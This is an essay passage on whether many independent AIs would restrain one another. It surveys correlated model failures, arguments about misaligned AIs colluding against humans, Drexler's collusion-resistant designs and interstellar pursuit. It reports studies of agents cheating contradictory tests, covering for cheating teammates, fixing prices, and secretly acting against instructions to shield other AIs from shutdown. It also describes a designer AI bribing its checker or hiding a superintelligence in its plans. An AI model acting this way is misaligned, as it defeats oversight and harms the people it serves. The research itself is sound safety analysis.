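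Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found nearly the opposite in programming. They gave twelve models 224 problems, and the stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure. The low correlation between Claude and Gemini supports the same conclusion. Multiple-choice questions may explain part of the difference, because those missed by good models often have one especially tempting wrong answer. So it is unclear whether the failures of future AIs will be more similar or less similar than those of present ones.

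Nogueira and colleagues confirmed that mixing models is better than repeating one. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that potential gain. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must handle, though this may be partly because there were about twice as many edge-case tests. This overlap is a bad sign for seed AIs, because an AI far more capable than its builders would be an extreme case for any method of making it safe.

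These studies all measure mistakes on questions and code, and a model can give a wrong answer without being any less benevolent. Models from different developers cheat at widely different rates, which suggests that their conduct varies a good deal too. But their bad conduct could still have the same causes.

### Where shared failures come from

Some shared causes come from how developers build their models. Developers train on much of the same text, and Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data pipelines and text written by other models as possible reasons for the similarity they found. Developers also distill models, which means training them directly on a larger model's output. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that this can pass the larger model's exploitable defects to every model distilled from it. A hundred projects that distilled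 the same model might therefore all inherit the same flaw.

Architecture, the basic layout of a model's computations, has a limited effect on whether models make the same errors. In the larger of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. Models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. Goel and colleagues reported that even Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not add enough diversity. They also found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among models given additional training to follow instructions, so training methods may be partly responsible for the rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that apparently independent models may share vulnerabilities because separately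 developed systems come to process information in similar ways.

AIs trained by similar methods could easily fail to be benevolent in the same way. Any developer that relies on human ratings risks rewarding a model for merely sounding considerate, whatever data or architecture it uses.

Other causes lie in the problem itself, as they did for the students who misunderstood geometry. A new team with new methods would still lack a full definition of what is good for humanity and a safe way to test an AI that can overpower people. It is hard to say how much of the total risk comes from difficulties like these, but diversity cannot reduce that part of it.

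### What it would take to make AIs really different

Knight and Leveson concluded that leaving diversity to chance may not work. Hardware designers look for ways all their spare parts could fail together, then change the designs to prevent it. A builder of seed AIs could likewise choose designs that would go wrong for different reasons. For example, an AI that learns its values from human ratings fails if the ratings reward flattery, while one whose designers write out its goals fails if they leave out something important.

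Easy changes make AI errors only slightly less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that when models translated informal requirements into formal logic, using two deliberately different formal languages instead of one reduced the rate of identical errors from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the instructions given to a model made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed.

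Making the AIs more different from one another costs more. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that *N* independent versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one, though language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Using language models may also make the versions less independent. If twenty AI projects with different designs all use the same model to write their code, that model's mistakes could end up in all twenty.

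Unfamiliar designs might also be less likely to succeed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so a model can be different without being worse. But researchers can measure accuracy on those tasks. The builders of a seed AI with an unusual design would have fewer experts, fewer tools and a shorter record of known faults to draw on, so they would probably overlook more problems.

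An unfamiliar design can be worth building even if it is much less likely to succeed. Suppose a team has already built twenty AIs by a method that has a 25% chance of being sound. Another AI of the same kind adds practically nothing to the chance of at least one success. An AI with an independent design and only a 2% chance of being benevolent adds 1.5 percentage points. Raising the total from 25% to 50% would take 21 such designs, if all of them were independent of each other and of the first method.

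But diversity also makes mixed outcomes, with both benevolent and bad AIs, more likely. If two AIs each have a 20% chance of being benevolent and come from the same method, there is a 24% chance that at least one is benevolent and a 16% chance that both are. If they come from independent methods, those chances become 36% and 4%. The 21 unfamiliar designs would add about 20 bad AIs on average, so building them makes sense only if a benevolent AI could survive alongside that many bad ones.

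## Whether many AIs would restrain one another

On Earth, a benevolent AI could survive among bad ones only if something held the bad ones back. Mark Waser had argued that several Friendly AIs could at least correct each other's mistakes. In *One or more AIs??*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied with a letter he had written a year earlier to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In the letter, he argued that people distinguish too sharply between one mind and many because human minds cannot merge, whereas AIs might be able to.

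### Two messengers or one

Yudkowsky imagined a society that sends its urgent messages by runner. A runner's knees, heart or stomach may fail, and any one failure ends the run, so the society learns never to rely on a single runner. Suppose each of these three parts has an independent 10% chance of failing. One runner then gets through 0.9^3 = 73% of the time, and at least one of two runners gets through 93% of the time. If the two could merge into one runner with a spare for every part, that runner would fail only if both copies of the same part failed, and so would get through (1 − 0.1^2)^3 = 97% of the time.

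The advantage of merging is small in this example, since three separate runners would do slightly better than the merged pair, at 98%. But it grows quickly with the number of parts. If a runner has fifty parts that each fail 10% of the time, a dozen separate runners have a 6% chance of delivering the message, while a merged pair has a 61% chance. Four merged runners do about as well as a thousand separate ones, as Yudkowsky suggested they might. He thought a society that still insisted on separate runners would be following a rule whose reason no longer applied. If a problem is too hard for one large AI with built-in spares, splitting that AI into several won't solve it.

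The arithmetic works only if the merged runner can tell which part has failed. That is easy with a knee, but when two copies of an AI's moral judgement disagree, it may not be obvious which is at fault. A fault can also spread inside a merged system, since an AI that rewrites its own goals might overwrite the spare copy. Waser wanted strong partitions largely for this reason. Yudkowsky was right that redundancy doesn't require separate AIs, but a single AI would still need partitions that stop its own mistakes from spreading.

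### Paperclips and staples

The rest of the letter is about AIs that are not Friendly at all. One AI cares only about paperclips and another only about staples, and they are about equally strong. Fighting would be wasteful, so they might agree to divide the solar system. Each gets more if they also divide whatever humans were using.

Suppose two AIs share a world with 100 units of resources, of which humans use 10. If the AIs fight, the war destroys 20 units and each AI has an even chance of taking the remaining 80, so each gets 40 on average. If they make peace and leave humans alone, each gets 45. If they make peace and take the human share too, each gets 50, and humans lose everything even though the two AIs restrain each other perfectly.

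To be included in the deal, humans would need some way to make each AI lose more than 5 units. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans with such a threat could also use it against a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples. The hard part is building an AI that values people for their own sake, and he thought this was much the same problem for a thousand AIs as for one.

He also offered an explanation for why the opposite seems natural. Evolution gave humans an instinct for fairness because it benefited them in dealings with rough equals, and they still apply it where it no longer does, just as they still like sugar when food is plentiful. People therefore tend to extend the laws they make among themselves to those who lack the power to demand it, though this can take a long time, as it did with the vote for some groups. An AI that merely calculated its best deal would have no such tendency.

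But two rival AIs can give humans leverage that one AI can't. If the AIs have 50 and 49 units of strength and humanity has 5, any two of the three can defeat the third, so in principle humans have as much bargaining power as either AI. This leverage is fragile, because if the weaker AI drops to 40, the stronger one can beat it and humanity together. Humans also have to be able to make a deal that an AI would trust, and to know whether the AI will keep its side.

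### Deals that people cannot join

Yudkowsky later denied that people could make such deals with superintelligences. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

Game theory gives a reason to think that reading each other's code could help AIs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. If one player's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the other player must submit the same program to avoid being betrayed. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*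 (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) cites arguments of this kind for the view that AIs may be able to cooperate simply because they know they are alike.

In Yudkowsky's example, people ask one of two dissimilar AIs to design tiny machines and the other to check the designs. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, and a checker that can verify the commitment has good reason to approve them. Alternatively, the designer could hide a new superintelligence in its plans, visible to the checker but not to the humans, that would divide the universe between the two AIs.

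Both versions need AIs of superhuman ability, and Yudkowsky said that human-level minds could not verify the commitment. Rival AIs might therefore restrain each other for some time before they learned to combine, though it is unclear how long. People cannot read a trained model's intentions from its parameters, and its owner could alter the model after an inspection. More capable AIs may find a way around both problems, for instance by jointly building a new AI that each has examined.

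An alliance of AIs against humans would be unstable without verified commitments, because its members would know they were going to compete with one another for everything afterwards. If striking first gave a large advantage, each would have a reason to break the agreement early, or to win human trust by exposing the others.

*Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book, predicts that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to the book, warns that AIs could check one another and still act towards humans as a government that nobody checks. Courts have a mild version of this problem, since prosecutors and defence lawyers deal with each other far more often than with any one defendant. The system still works tolerably well, but lawyers have to live among their clients and couldn't get rid of everyone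 else, which may not be true of AIs.

Other writers disagree about which alliance would form. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that hostile AIs would side together even if people, who decide where and under what conditions to start them, tried to play them off against each other. A reply, *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, argues that partly aligned AIs would ally around the one thing they share, some concern for humanity. The hostile ones might then form a rival bloc.

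If each of twenty AIs has Goertzel's 20% chance of being benevolent, then on average four will be benevolent and sixteen won't. Four that share a goal could well be the largest bloc if the other sixteen all want different things and can't trust one another. But the four are heavily outnumbered if the sixteen can make binding deals, or if they want the same thing because the same flawed method produced them.

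### Drexler's answer

Drexler published his own view in the report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) and restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He recalls that in about 1990, well before Yudkowsky's letter, Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

Drexler suggests that superhuman ability could come from many limited systems, organised roughly like a company, and he objects to picturing "the AIs" as a single side that faces humanity. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to criticise them. People would choose a plan with advice from further systems. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, while others checked that the work stayed within the budget and the law.

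Whether such systems could conspire depends on how people arrange them. According to Drexler, collusion is easier when the actors are few or similar, and when a partial conspiracy is enough. It is also easier when they can communicate freely, interact repeatedly, see what the others do, and know that these conditions hold. A designer can reverse each of these conditions by using many different systems, limiting communication between them, and giving each question to a fixed model that retains nothing from earlier questions. Drexler adds that most of these choices are good engineering anyway.

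The arrangement works best when one honest critic is enough to foil a deception. If each critic independently has an 80% chance of joining the deception, all the critics in a group of ten will join 11% of the time, and all those in a group of twenty about 1% of the time. Goertzel's poor odds would then be good enough, though they are useless for the kind of majority vote Waser wanted.

People still have to recognise the honest critic. If one system points to a specific fault that people can confirm for themselves, the other nineteen cannot hide it. But dishonest critics can also raise false alarms about good plans, and if people can't judge who is right, they have to go back to counting votes. Yudkowsky thinks people could not judge the plans that matter most, because those plans would exploit facts about the world that only the AI had discovered. That may be true of some plans, but confirming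 a flaw is often easier than finding it.

Drexler's case is much weaker for seed AIs that their builders have released, because his safeguards are choices made by someone who controls every system. AIs with different owners, or loose on the internet, could communicate freely, remember past dealings and rewrite their own goals. Dispersal reliably provides only two of the conditions that hinder collusion: large numbers and, if the builders work to ensure it, variety.

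### A model of AIs that shut one another down

*“Redundant” AI alignment* models mutual restraint mathematically. It assumes that people already know how to make an AI serve a given person, and that they create *n* such AIs to serve different people. Each AI has a capability *x* and a chance *p* of going out of control. The others can shut down a rogue if their joint power *C* is greater than its capability; otherwise, the rogue causes a catastrophe.

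The model has four cases, which differ in how *C* depends on the other AIs. An example with ten AIs, each with a capability of 1, shows the differences.

In the first case the AIs don't cooperate, so *C* is the capability of the strongest of the others. Only the most capable AI can then escape, and the chance of catastrophe is the chance that it goes wrong. Adding more AIs makes no difference if each has the same chance *p* of going wrong, but it makes catastrophe more likely if *p* rises with capability, because the most capable AI in a larger group tends to be more capable.

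In the second case the AIs cooperate perfectly, and *C* is the sum of their capabilities. Nine AIs have a combined capability of 9 against a rogue's 1, and larger groups are almost always safer.

The third case adds a penalty for working together. The total capability of a group of *M* AIs is multiplied by *M*^(−*c*), where *c* is 0 for perfect cooperation and 1 or more for no cooperation. The AIs choose the group that gives them the most power. With *c* at 0.5, nine AIs with a capability of 1 each have a joint power of 9/√9 = 3.

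The last case multiplies the AIs' joint power by a number *a*, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching an escaper. The author expects *a* to be below 1 more often than not, because a rogue can hide its intentions until the best moment. If *a* is 0.37, the nine AIs have a joint power of 1.1, barely enough to restrain a rogue.

Those last two values are the middle of the ranges the author proposes. The cost *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The logarithm of *a* follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so the rogue has the advantage about 84% of the time. The chance *p* follows a distribution with a mean of 5%.

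At the middle values, in a group of nine equally capable AIs, the others can stop one that goes rogue, but in a group of eight they can't. If each of the eight has a 5% chance of going rogue, the chance of catastrophe is 34%, compared with 5% for a single AI. A small society of AIs can therefore be much more dangerous than one AI, even in a model where a larger society would be safe.

Real AIs would not be equally capable. The author assumes that improvements compound, so differences in capability grow over time. Early on, an AI one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as capable as the median. With 95% confidence, the chance of catastrophe is then no more than 15% with ten AIs and no more than 1% with 200. Later, an AI equally far above the median is about 24 times as capable, and the chance of catastrophe is quite likely to exceed 10% even with 200 AIs. The author recommends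 redundancy for the early period but expects it to become less effective, perhaps quickly.

Even the early results are probably too favourable. The model draws each AI's capability independently and treats each loss of control as an independent event, though AIs built by similar methods may well go wrong together. It also leaves out collusion, since in the formula for *C* every other AI helps to catch the rogue, including any that have gone out of control themselves. The author mentions both problems but does not work them out.

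Counting rogue AIs as guards makes little difference if 5% of the AIs go wrong, but a large difference at Goertzel's odds, which give sixteen rogues out of twenty. If only the four benevolent AIs act as guards, and all twenty are equally capable, the guards' joint power at the middle values is 0.74, too little to stop even one rogue. Some of the sixteen might also oppose another rogue to protect themselves, but they would have no reason to protect people as well.

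### When one AI pulls ahead

Even Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a society of AIs gives "no protection" if one member's ethics change during a hard takeoff, the extreme case of diverging capabilities. Whether the other AIs could respond in time would depend on how fast the takeoff was.

How much it helps to have more AIs depends on how fast one of them can improve. Suppose that all the AIs start out equal, and that one begins doubling its capability at regular intervals while the rest cooperate perfectly but stand still. It overtakes nine others combined after 3.2 doublings, and 199 others after 7.6. Having twenty times as many AIs therefore delays this by about four and a half doublings. That is four and a half years if each doubling takes a year, which is enough time to notice the danger and act on it, but only four and a half days if each takes a day.

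Having many AIs is thus a weak defence against one that grows quickly. It would help more if the others improved at the same rate, but then all of them would have to keep modifying themselves, and each round of changes could shift their values.

### Whether AIs report a cheating teammate

None of these arguments used evidence about how AIs behave towards each other, because until recently there was very little. Researchers can now put several AI agents together and observe them. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ran 420 teams of three agents, using seven models. Each agent had a programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. In one task, the instructions gave the normal rule for leap years, but one test counted 1900 as a leap year.

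Each team had a fourth member whose messages the researchers had written in advance. In some teams, it said that it had cheated and that everyone did so with such tests. In others, it said that it had left the bad test failing and had explained this in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

In the teams with a cheating teammate, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user about the cheating in 90% to 97% of its final reports, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87%. The other five models did so in 0% to 20%. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, submitted its work as soon as the tests passed and never read the message, which explains its low rate. Agents running the other four models usually read the message but didn't report the cheating. When the researchers told agents that a human auditor would review the team's chat, the overall reporting rate was 31%, compared with 29% when they didn't, a difference that could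 easily be chance.

The two models that reported cheating were also the only two that never cheated. The other five cheated in most of their attempts when the fourth member was silent. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a group of AIs adds little restraint beyond what its members already have. The evidence is thin, since both honest models come from one company and reporting a teammate had no negative consequences for them.

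Bad examples also spread. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 78% cheated when the fourth member was silent, 98% after it admitted cheating, and 45% after it described the honest course. Across all seven models, the cheating rates were 63%, 66% and 56%. The effect was much smaller there because several models cheated almost always or never. Some cheating agents adopted the excuse and described cheating as the team's norm.

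This is a drawback of putting AIs in close contact so that they can correct each other. Twenty AIs that start with different faults may pick up one another's, and a vote among them is worth less once they have influenced one another. The honest example shows that influence can also help. However, in 60 extra teams that mixed models from different companies, cheating was more common after a teammate cheated (72%) than after one stayed silent (60%), and it was no less common after one was honest (65%). Those groups were too small for firm conclusions.

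### Rivals that fix prices

Simulated markets resemble the story of the paperclips and staples more closely, because the AIs have conflicting interests but can gain by colluding at the expense of their customers, who have no part in the deal. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case that Andon Labs reported in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated business, proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted to itself that the coordination had worked.

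In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily collusion between AI agents breaks down. They had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open language model, set prices against each other over many rounds. They told some agents (the "patient" ones) to maximise long-term profit and others to consider only immediate gains. The table gives final prices relative to the level expected under ordinary competition.

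| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
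| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results support much of Drexler's list. Collusion weakened when the agents had different aims, information or kinds of software, and it nearly vanished with five sellers. But three agents pushed prices higher than two did, though they took longer to settle, so adding one more AI can make collusion worse. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not help either, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. To get AIs to restrain one another, it would therefore be better to vary their goals and methods than to combine strong and weak versions of one model.

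Five superintelligences might manage to collude even though five of these agents failed to. The agents had to infer each other's intentions from prices, and AIs that could negotiate openly or inspect each other's code would find collusion much easier.

Agents that have begun to collude may not stop when the reason for it goes away. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that agents which had colluded for a reward carried on after the reward ended, even when the researchers told them it had. When the researchers replaced one partner, the other kept up the habit, and if the reward was still on offer, collusion formed again around that agent, even with newcomers from other model families. Wiping the agents' memories stopped the collusion, but a partial wipe often did not. This counts in favour of Drexler's fixed models, which remember nothing between questions, and against relying on a society of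 long-lived AIs to recover once people have removed the worst offender.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) cites a classification of three main failures in groups of AIs: collusion, conflict and miscoordination. It also considers how far the methods people use against human cartels could work on AIs. Making AIs distrust each other may prevent collusion but cause a conflict that harms the people around them, while making it easier for them to cooperate may reduce that risk but make collusion more likely. Even a group of benevolent AIs could fail to stop a rogue AI if each waited for another to act.

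### How AIs treat their own kind

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that people cooperate in 20% to 50% of choices across studies of the prisoner's dilemma. Every model tested either cooperated far more than people or did not cooperate at all. Arguments from human history assume that AIs would cooperate about as much as people do, but a balance of power among AIs like these might be much more peaceful or much more ruthless than one among states.

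Similarity doesn't have a consistent effect on cooperation either. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found that telling a model it was playing against itself made it cooperate more in some cases and less in others.

Perrault and Wilder studied why AIs cooperate. The reason matters because AIs with different motives can be expected to behave differently when their interests diverge. The study placed models in a simulated economy where each AI had to earn credits to cover its running costs and would be shut down if it ran out. The models chose between giving more to themselves and giving more to another AI.

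Perrault and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Sol valued another AI's credits as highly as its own when the prompt described that AI as its continuation, as a "fork" of itself or as having similar goals. It often accepted its own shutdown to earn its "continuation" 10,000 credits, but almost never to earn them for a "fork". The two descriptions were identical apart from that word. It was more generous when future partners would learn of its choices, so it also seemed to care about its reputation. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved in broadly similar ways.

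Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly every other AI as well as it treated itself, and would accept its own shutdown to keep another running. The main exception was an AI that spent its spare credits on video games. Publicity made little difference to Fable's choices. But when Fable read in the prompt that it was in an evaluation, repeated many times and scored on average credits, it began to favour copies of itself over other models.

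Both patterns could make AIs less likely to restrain each other. An AI that favours those with similar goals may do little to stop a rogue AI that shares them. An AI that is kind to all other AIs may hesitate to shut down a dangerous one. However, the experiment offered only credits for a shutdown, and Fable might choose differently if human lives were at stake.

There are some signs that AIs would be reluctant to restrain one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted against their instructions to protect another AI from shutdown. The cause is unknown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the researchers' possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to protect other AIs. One model, Claude Haiku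 4.5, refused openly and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal. Kahn also describes work at Google DeepMind in which models' efforts to save themselves almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. The peer-preservation study used no such prompts, so they probably don't explain its results.

Real incidents are just as hard to interpret. Perrault and Wilder note that in security incidents in 2026, OpenAI's models showed a strong tendency to cooperate with similar agents, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks. The public evidence doesn't show whether the agents cared about each other's success, shared a goal or simply found it easy to coordinate with near-copies. An AI that cared about a copy's success would keep helping it even if their interests came to conflict, while one that cooperated only because they shared a goal would stop.

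Perrault and Wilder warn that their results may not carry over to other settings, because current models' behaviour varies greatly with the wording of a prompt, and some models' responses included comments that the situation looked like a test. They expect later models to have more settled attitudes towards other AIs, since developers who want agents to work independently for long periods have reason to train such attitudes in. If so, whether AIs restrain one another will depend partly on how their developers train them, and with many independent developers, nobody could make that choice for all of them.

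## Whether physical distance protects

Even if AIs on the same planet do not reliably restrain one another, a benevolent AI might survive somewhere the hostile ones cannot reach. None of the six objections in Yudkowsky's reply disputed that distance would help. Distance could keep a hostile AI away permanently, or delay it until the benevolent AI is strong enough to defend itself. Permanent separation would work however capable the hostile AI became, but a delay would work only if the benevolent AI used the time better than the hostile one did.

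### On Earth and on Mars

The distance between two data centres on Earth protects them against fires and floods but hardly at all against a hostile AI. A signal travels halfway around the world through optical fibre in about a tenth of a second, and a one-terabyte program takes about 13 minutes to copy over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. An AI that broke into a distant machine could be running there within an hour. Cutting the cables would help, but people carry drives between buildings, and a missile can reach any building on Earth in under an hour.

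Mars is much further away, but may still not be far enough. In 2012 Elon Musk showed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, around the headquarters of his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said colonising Mars would let people escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. According to Gizmodo, Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists and wipe them out there too. Musk was reportedly speechless, and later invested in DeepMind. Business Insider and Fox News also carry the story, but they don't add independent support, because Gizmodo and Business Insider both took it from The New York Times, and Fox News took it from Business Insider. In the Fox News version, the AI accompanies the colonists instead of following them.

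The objection is sound. A spacecraft takes roughly six to nine months to reach Mars, which would give a colony some warning, but a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes. A hostile AI could transmit a copy of itself if any computer on Mars would run it. Weapons might be nearly as fast. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes a warning by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that giant lasers might deliver destructive energy across the inner solar system in about the time a ballistic missile takes to cross the Earth. A colony could refuse all incoming data, but that would be hard if it depended on Earth for software, and would not stop a laser.

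### A chase between stars

The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so even a message takes more than four years to get there. Suppose that a benevolent seed AI leaves Earth at half the speed of light, and that ten years later a hostile AI sends a pursuer at nine-tenths of the speed of light. The seed AI is then 5 light years away. The pursuer gains 0.4 light years every year, so it catches up 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 years after its own launch, at a distance of 11.25 light years from Earth. In general, if the seed AI has a speed *v* and a head start of *h* years, a pursuer with a speed *w* catches it after

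*vh* / (*w* − *v*) years.

The result depends heavily on the difference in speed. A pursuer travelling at only 55% of the speed of light would need 100 years. If both ships had the same top speed, the pursuer would never catch up. A ship launched earlier will probably be slower because its builders had less time to improve it, unless both designs reach the same physical limit.

The seed AI also has to stop somewhere, since it can't grow much without a planet or asteroid for raw material. The table shows what happens at different destinations if the seed AI travels at half the speed of light and the pursuer, ten years behind, travels at nine-tenths.

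| Distance to destination | Seed AI arrives | Pursuer arrives | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years | year 8.4 | year 14.7 | 6.3 years |
| 8 light years | year 16 | year 18.9 | 2.9 years |
| 11.25 light years | year 22.5 | year 22.5 | none |
| 15 light years | year 30 | year 26.7 | none; the pursuer is there first |

A slower ship therefore does better to settle nearby, whereas a ship as fast as its pursuer has ten years to prepare wherever it goes. Six years may not be enough. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated in *Eternity in six hours* that automated machines starting with one square kilometre of solar panels could dismantle Mercury in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. After six years at that pace, the seed AI would have barely begun, while the AI that sent the pursuer would have had the resources of the whole solar system since before the pursuer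 left.

All of this assumes the pursuer knows where to go. There are more than a thousand star systems within 50 light years, and a small ship coasting between them would be hard to see. Armstrong and Sandberg expected a probe to briefly give off a characteristic pattern of radiation as it braked, which would make it easier to spot. A hostile AI could also send a pursuer to every star, and it would need few resources to do this if the pursuers could copy themselves.

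A million copies of one design may add almost nothing to the chance that any AI is benevolent, but if the design is good, they make it more likely that at least one escapes a hostile AI. If the hostile AI has an independent 90% chance of catching each fleeing ship, 44 ships give a 99% chance that at least one escapes.

### Attack and defence over long distances

A pursuer that reaches its target still has to defeat it. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay by Beren Millidge, describes a hypothetical war between two evenly matched civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. The attacker can use beams, projectiles travelling close to the speed of light, or invasion ships.

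A beam of light gives no warning, because nothing travels faster, but it can't change direction after firing. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit that also publishes on long-term risks, points out that an attacker in Andromeda would see a target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but anything that deliberately changes course could be almost anywhere by then. Dodging also works over much shorter distances. At 4.2 light years the total delay is 8.4 years. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, it would be about 265,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it after that time.

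Invasion ships have to slow down when they arrive, which takes a lot of fuel. A ship must carry its braking fuel from home and burn more fuel to accelerate that fuel, as an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains. According to Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, an attacker using a fusion rocket to stop a 30-gram machine must launch 20 kilograms if the machine travels at 50% of the speed of light, 13.6 tonnes at 80%, and more than a billion tonnes at 99%. The defender is already there and can draw power from the star and material from its planets.

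Projectiles don't need to brake, and they arrive soon after the light from their launch. One fired from 4.2 light years away at 99% of the speed of light would give about two weeks' warning. But at that speed, by Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, hitting a dust grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade, so a defender could protect its star system by surrounding it with debris.

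These arguments favour defence, though the details are uncertain. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's essay, raises nine objections, including that the essay's optics are wrong by ten orders of magnitude, but accepts that the main conclusion may survive. Some attackers might hide their approach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light is already halfway to Earth when its first light arrives. If it delayed all visible activity in each galaxy for long enough, others would not notice it until it reached them.

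Attackers may have little reason to try. According to Nautilus, Janne Korhonen, then an economics graduate student, argued in 2013 that even vastly superior aliens would be very unlikely to attack humanity, since wars are usually about resources. Neighbours might also see the attack and join in against the attacker. These reasons apply less to a hostile AI that wants every available resource, or one that sees a benevolent AI as a future threat and expects it to become harder to defeat.

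Even if defence has the advantage, a defender still needs some fraction of the attacker's resources. If a hundredth is enough, evenly matched galaxies are safe from each other, but a seed AI that landed six years ago and has a millionth of its enemy's resources is not safe. The people it is meant to protect may be more vulnerable than the AI itself, because an AI can spread its hardware among thousands of moving habitats, while people on a planet follow an orbit that an attacker can predict for millions of years.

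### How cheaply an AI could spread

Distance would protect more if crossing it took a lot of resources. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, using a swarm of solar collectors built from Mercury. They assumed the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into usable power, and that half of that power goes into the probes' motion. Each probe carries a rocket only for braking.

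| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Collection time, 30-gram machines | Collection time, 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The smaller machine, which weighs as much as a few dozen acorns, would contain an AI and the tools to build everything else on arrival. Nobody knows how to make one. Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies the weakest part of the plan. If there were ten times as much coarse dust, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the nearest galaxies. But even the 500-tonne machines, which assume much more cautious engineering, would take only thousands of years to power, a short time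 compared with the journey.

An AI that wants to escape needs only a few probes, and launching them would take little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg suggested that a persecuted group could leave so fast, or in such an unexpected direction, that nobody could catch it. They also described a countermeasure, in which a dominant power sends "police probes" everywhere first and leaves them in place to stop anyone else from settling. A hostile AI that finished its solar collectors before the benevolent AI left could do this with the energy from a few hours of sunlight.

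### Where pursuit becomes impossible

Under current physics, the expansion of the universe offers the only protection that no technology could overcome. The space between distant galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything inside that limit the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three move out of reach each year. In about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies bound by gravity will be cut off from every other group, so a disaster in one could not affect the rest. Until then, Ord notes, wars and ideologies could spread between groups.

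This also sets a limit to the chase. A ship that keeps to a fraction *v* of the speed of light can reach *v* times as far as light can, or 16.5*v* billion light years in today's distances. If its pursuer has a speed *w* and leaves after light has covered *x* billion light years, the pursuer can reach *w*(16.5 − *x*). The first ship can therefore get somewhere its pursuer will never reach if

*x* > 16.5 × (1 − *v*/*w*).

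For a seed AI at half the speed of light and a pursuer at nine-tenths, *x* has to exceed 7.3, which means a head start of about 10 billion years instead of ten years. Against a pursuer travelling at almost exactly the speed of light, a ship at 99% of light speed needs a head start of about 165 million years. Even at 99.9999%, it needs about 16,500 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's fugitives would have to match their pursuers' speed almost perfectly or keep their direction secret.

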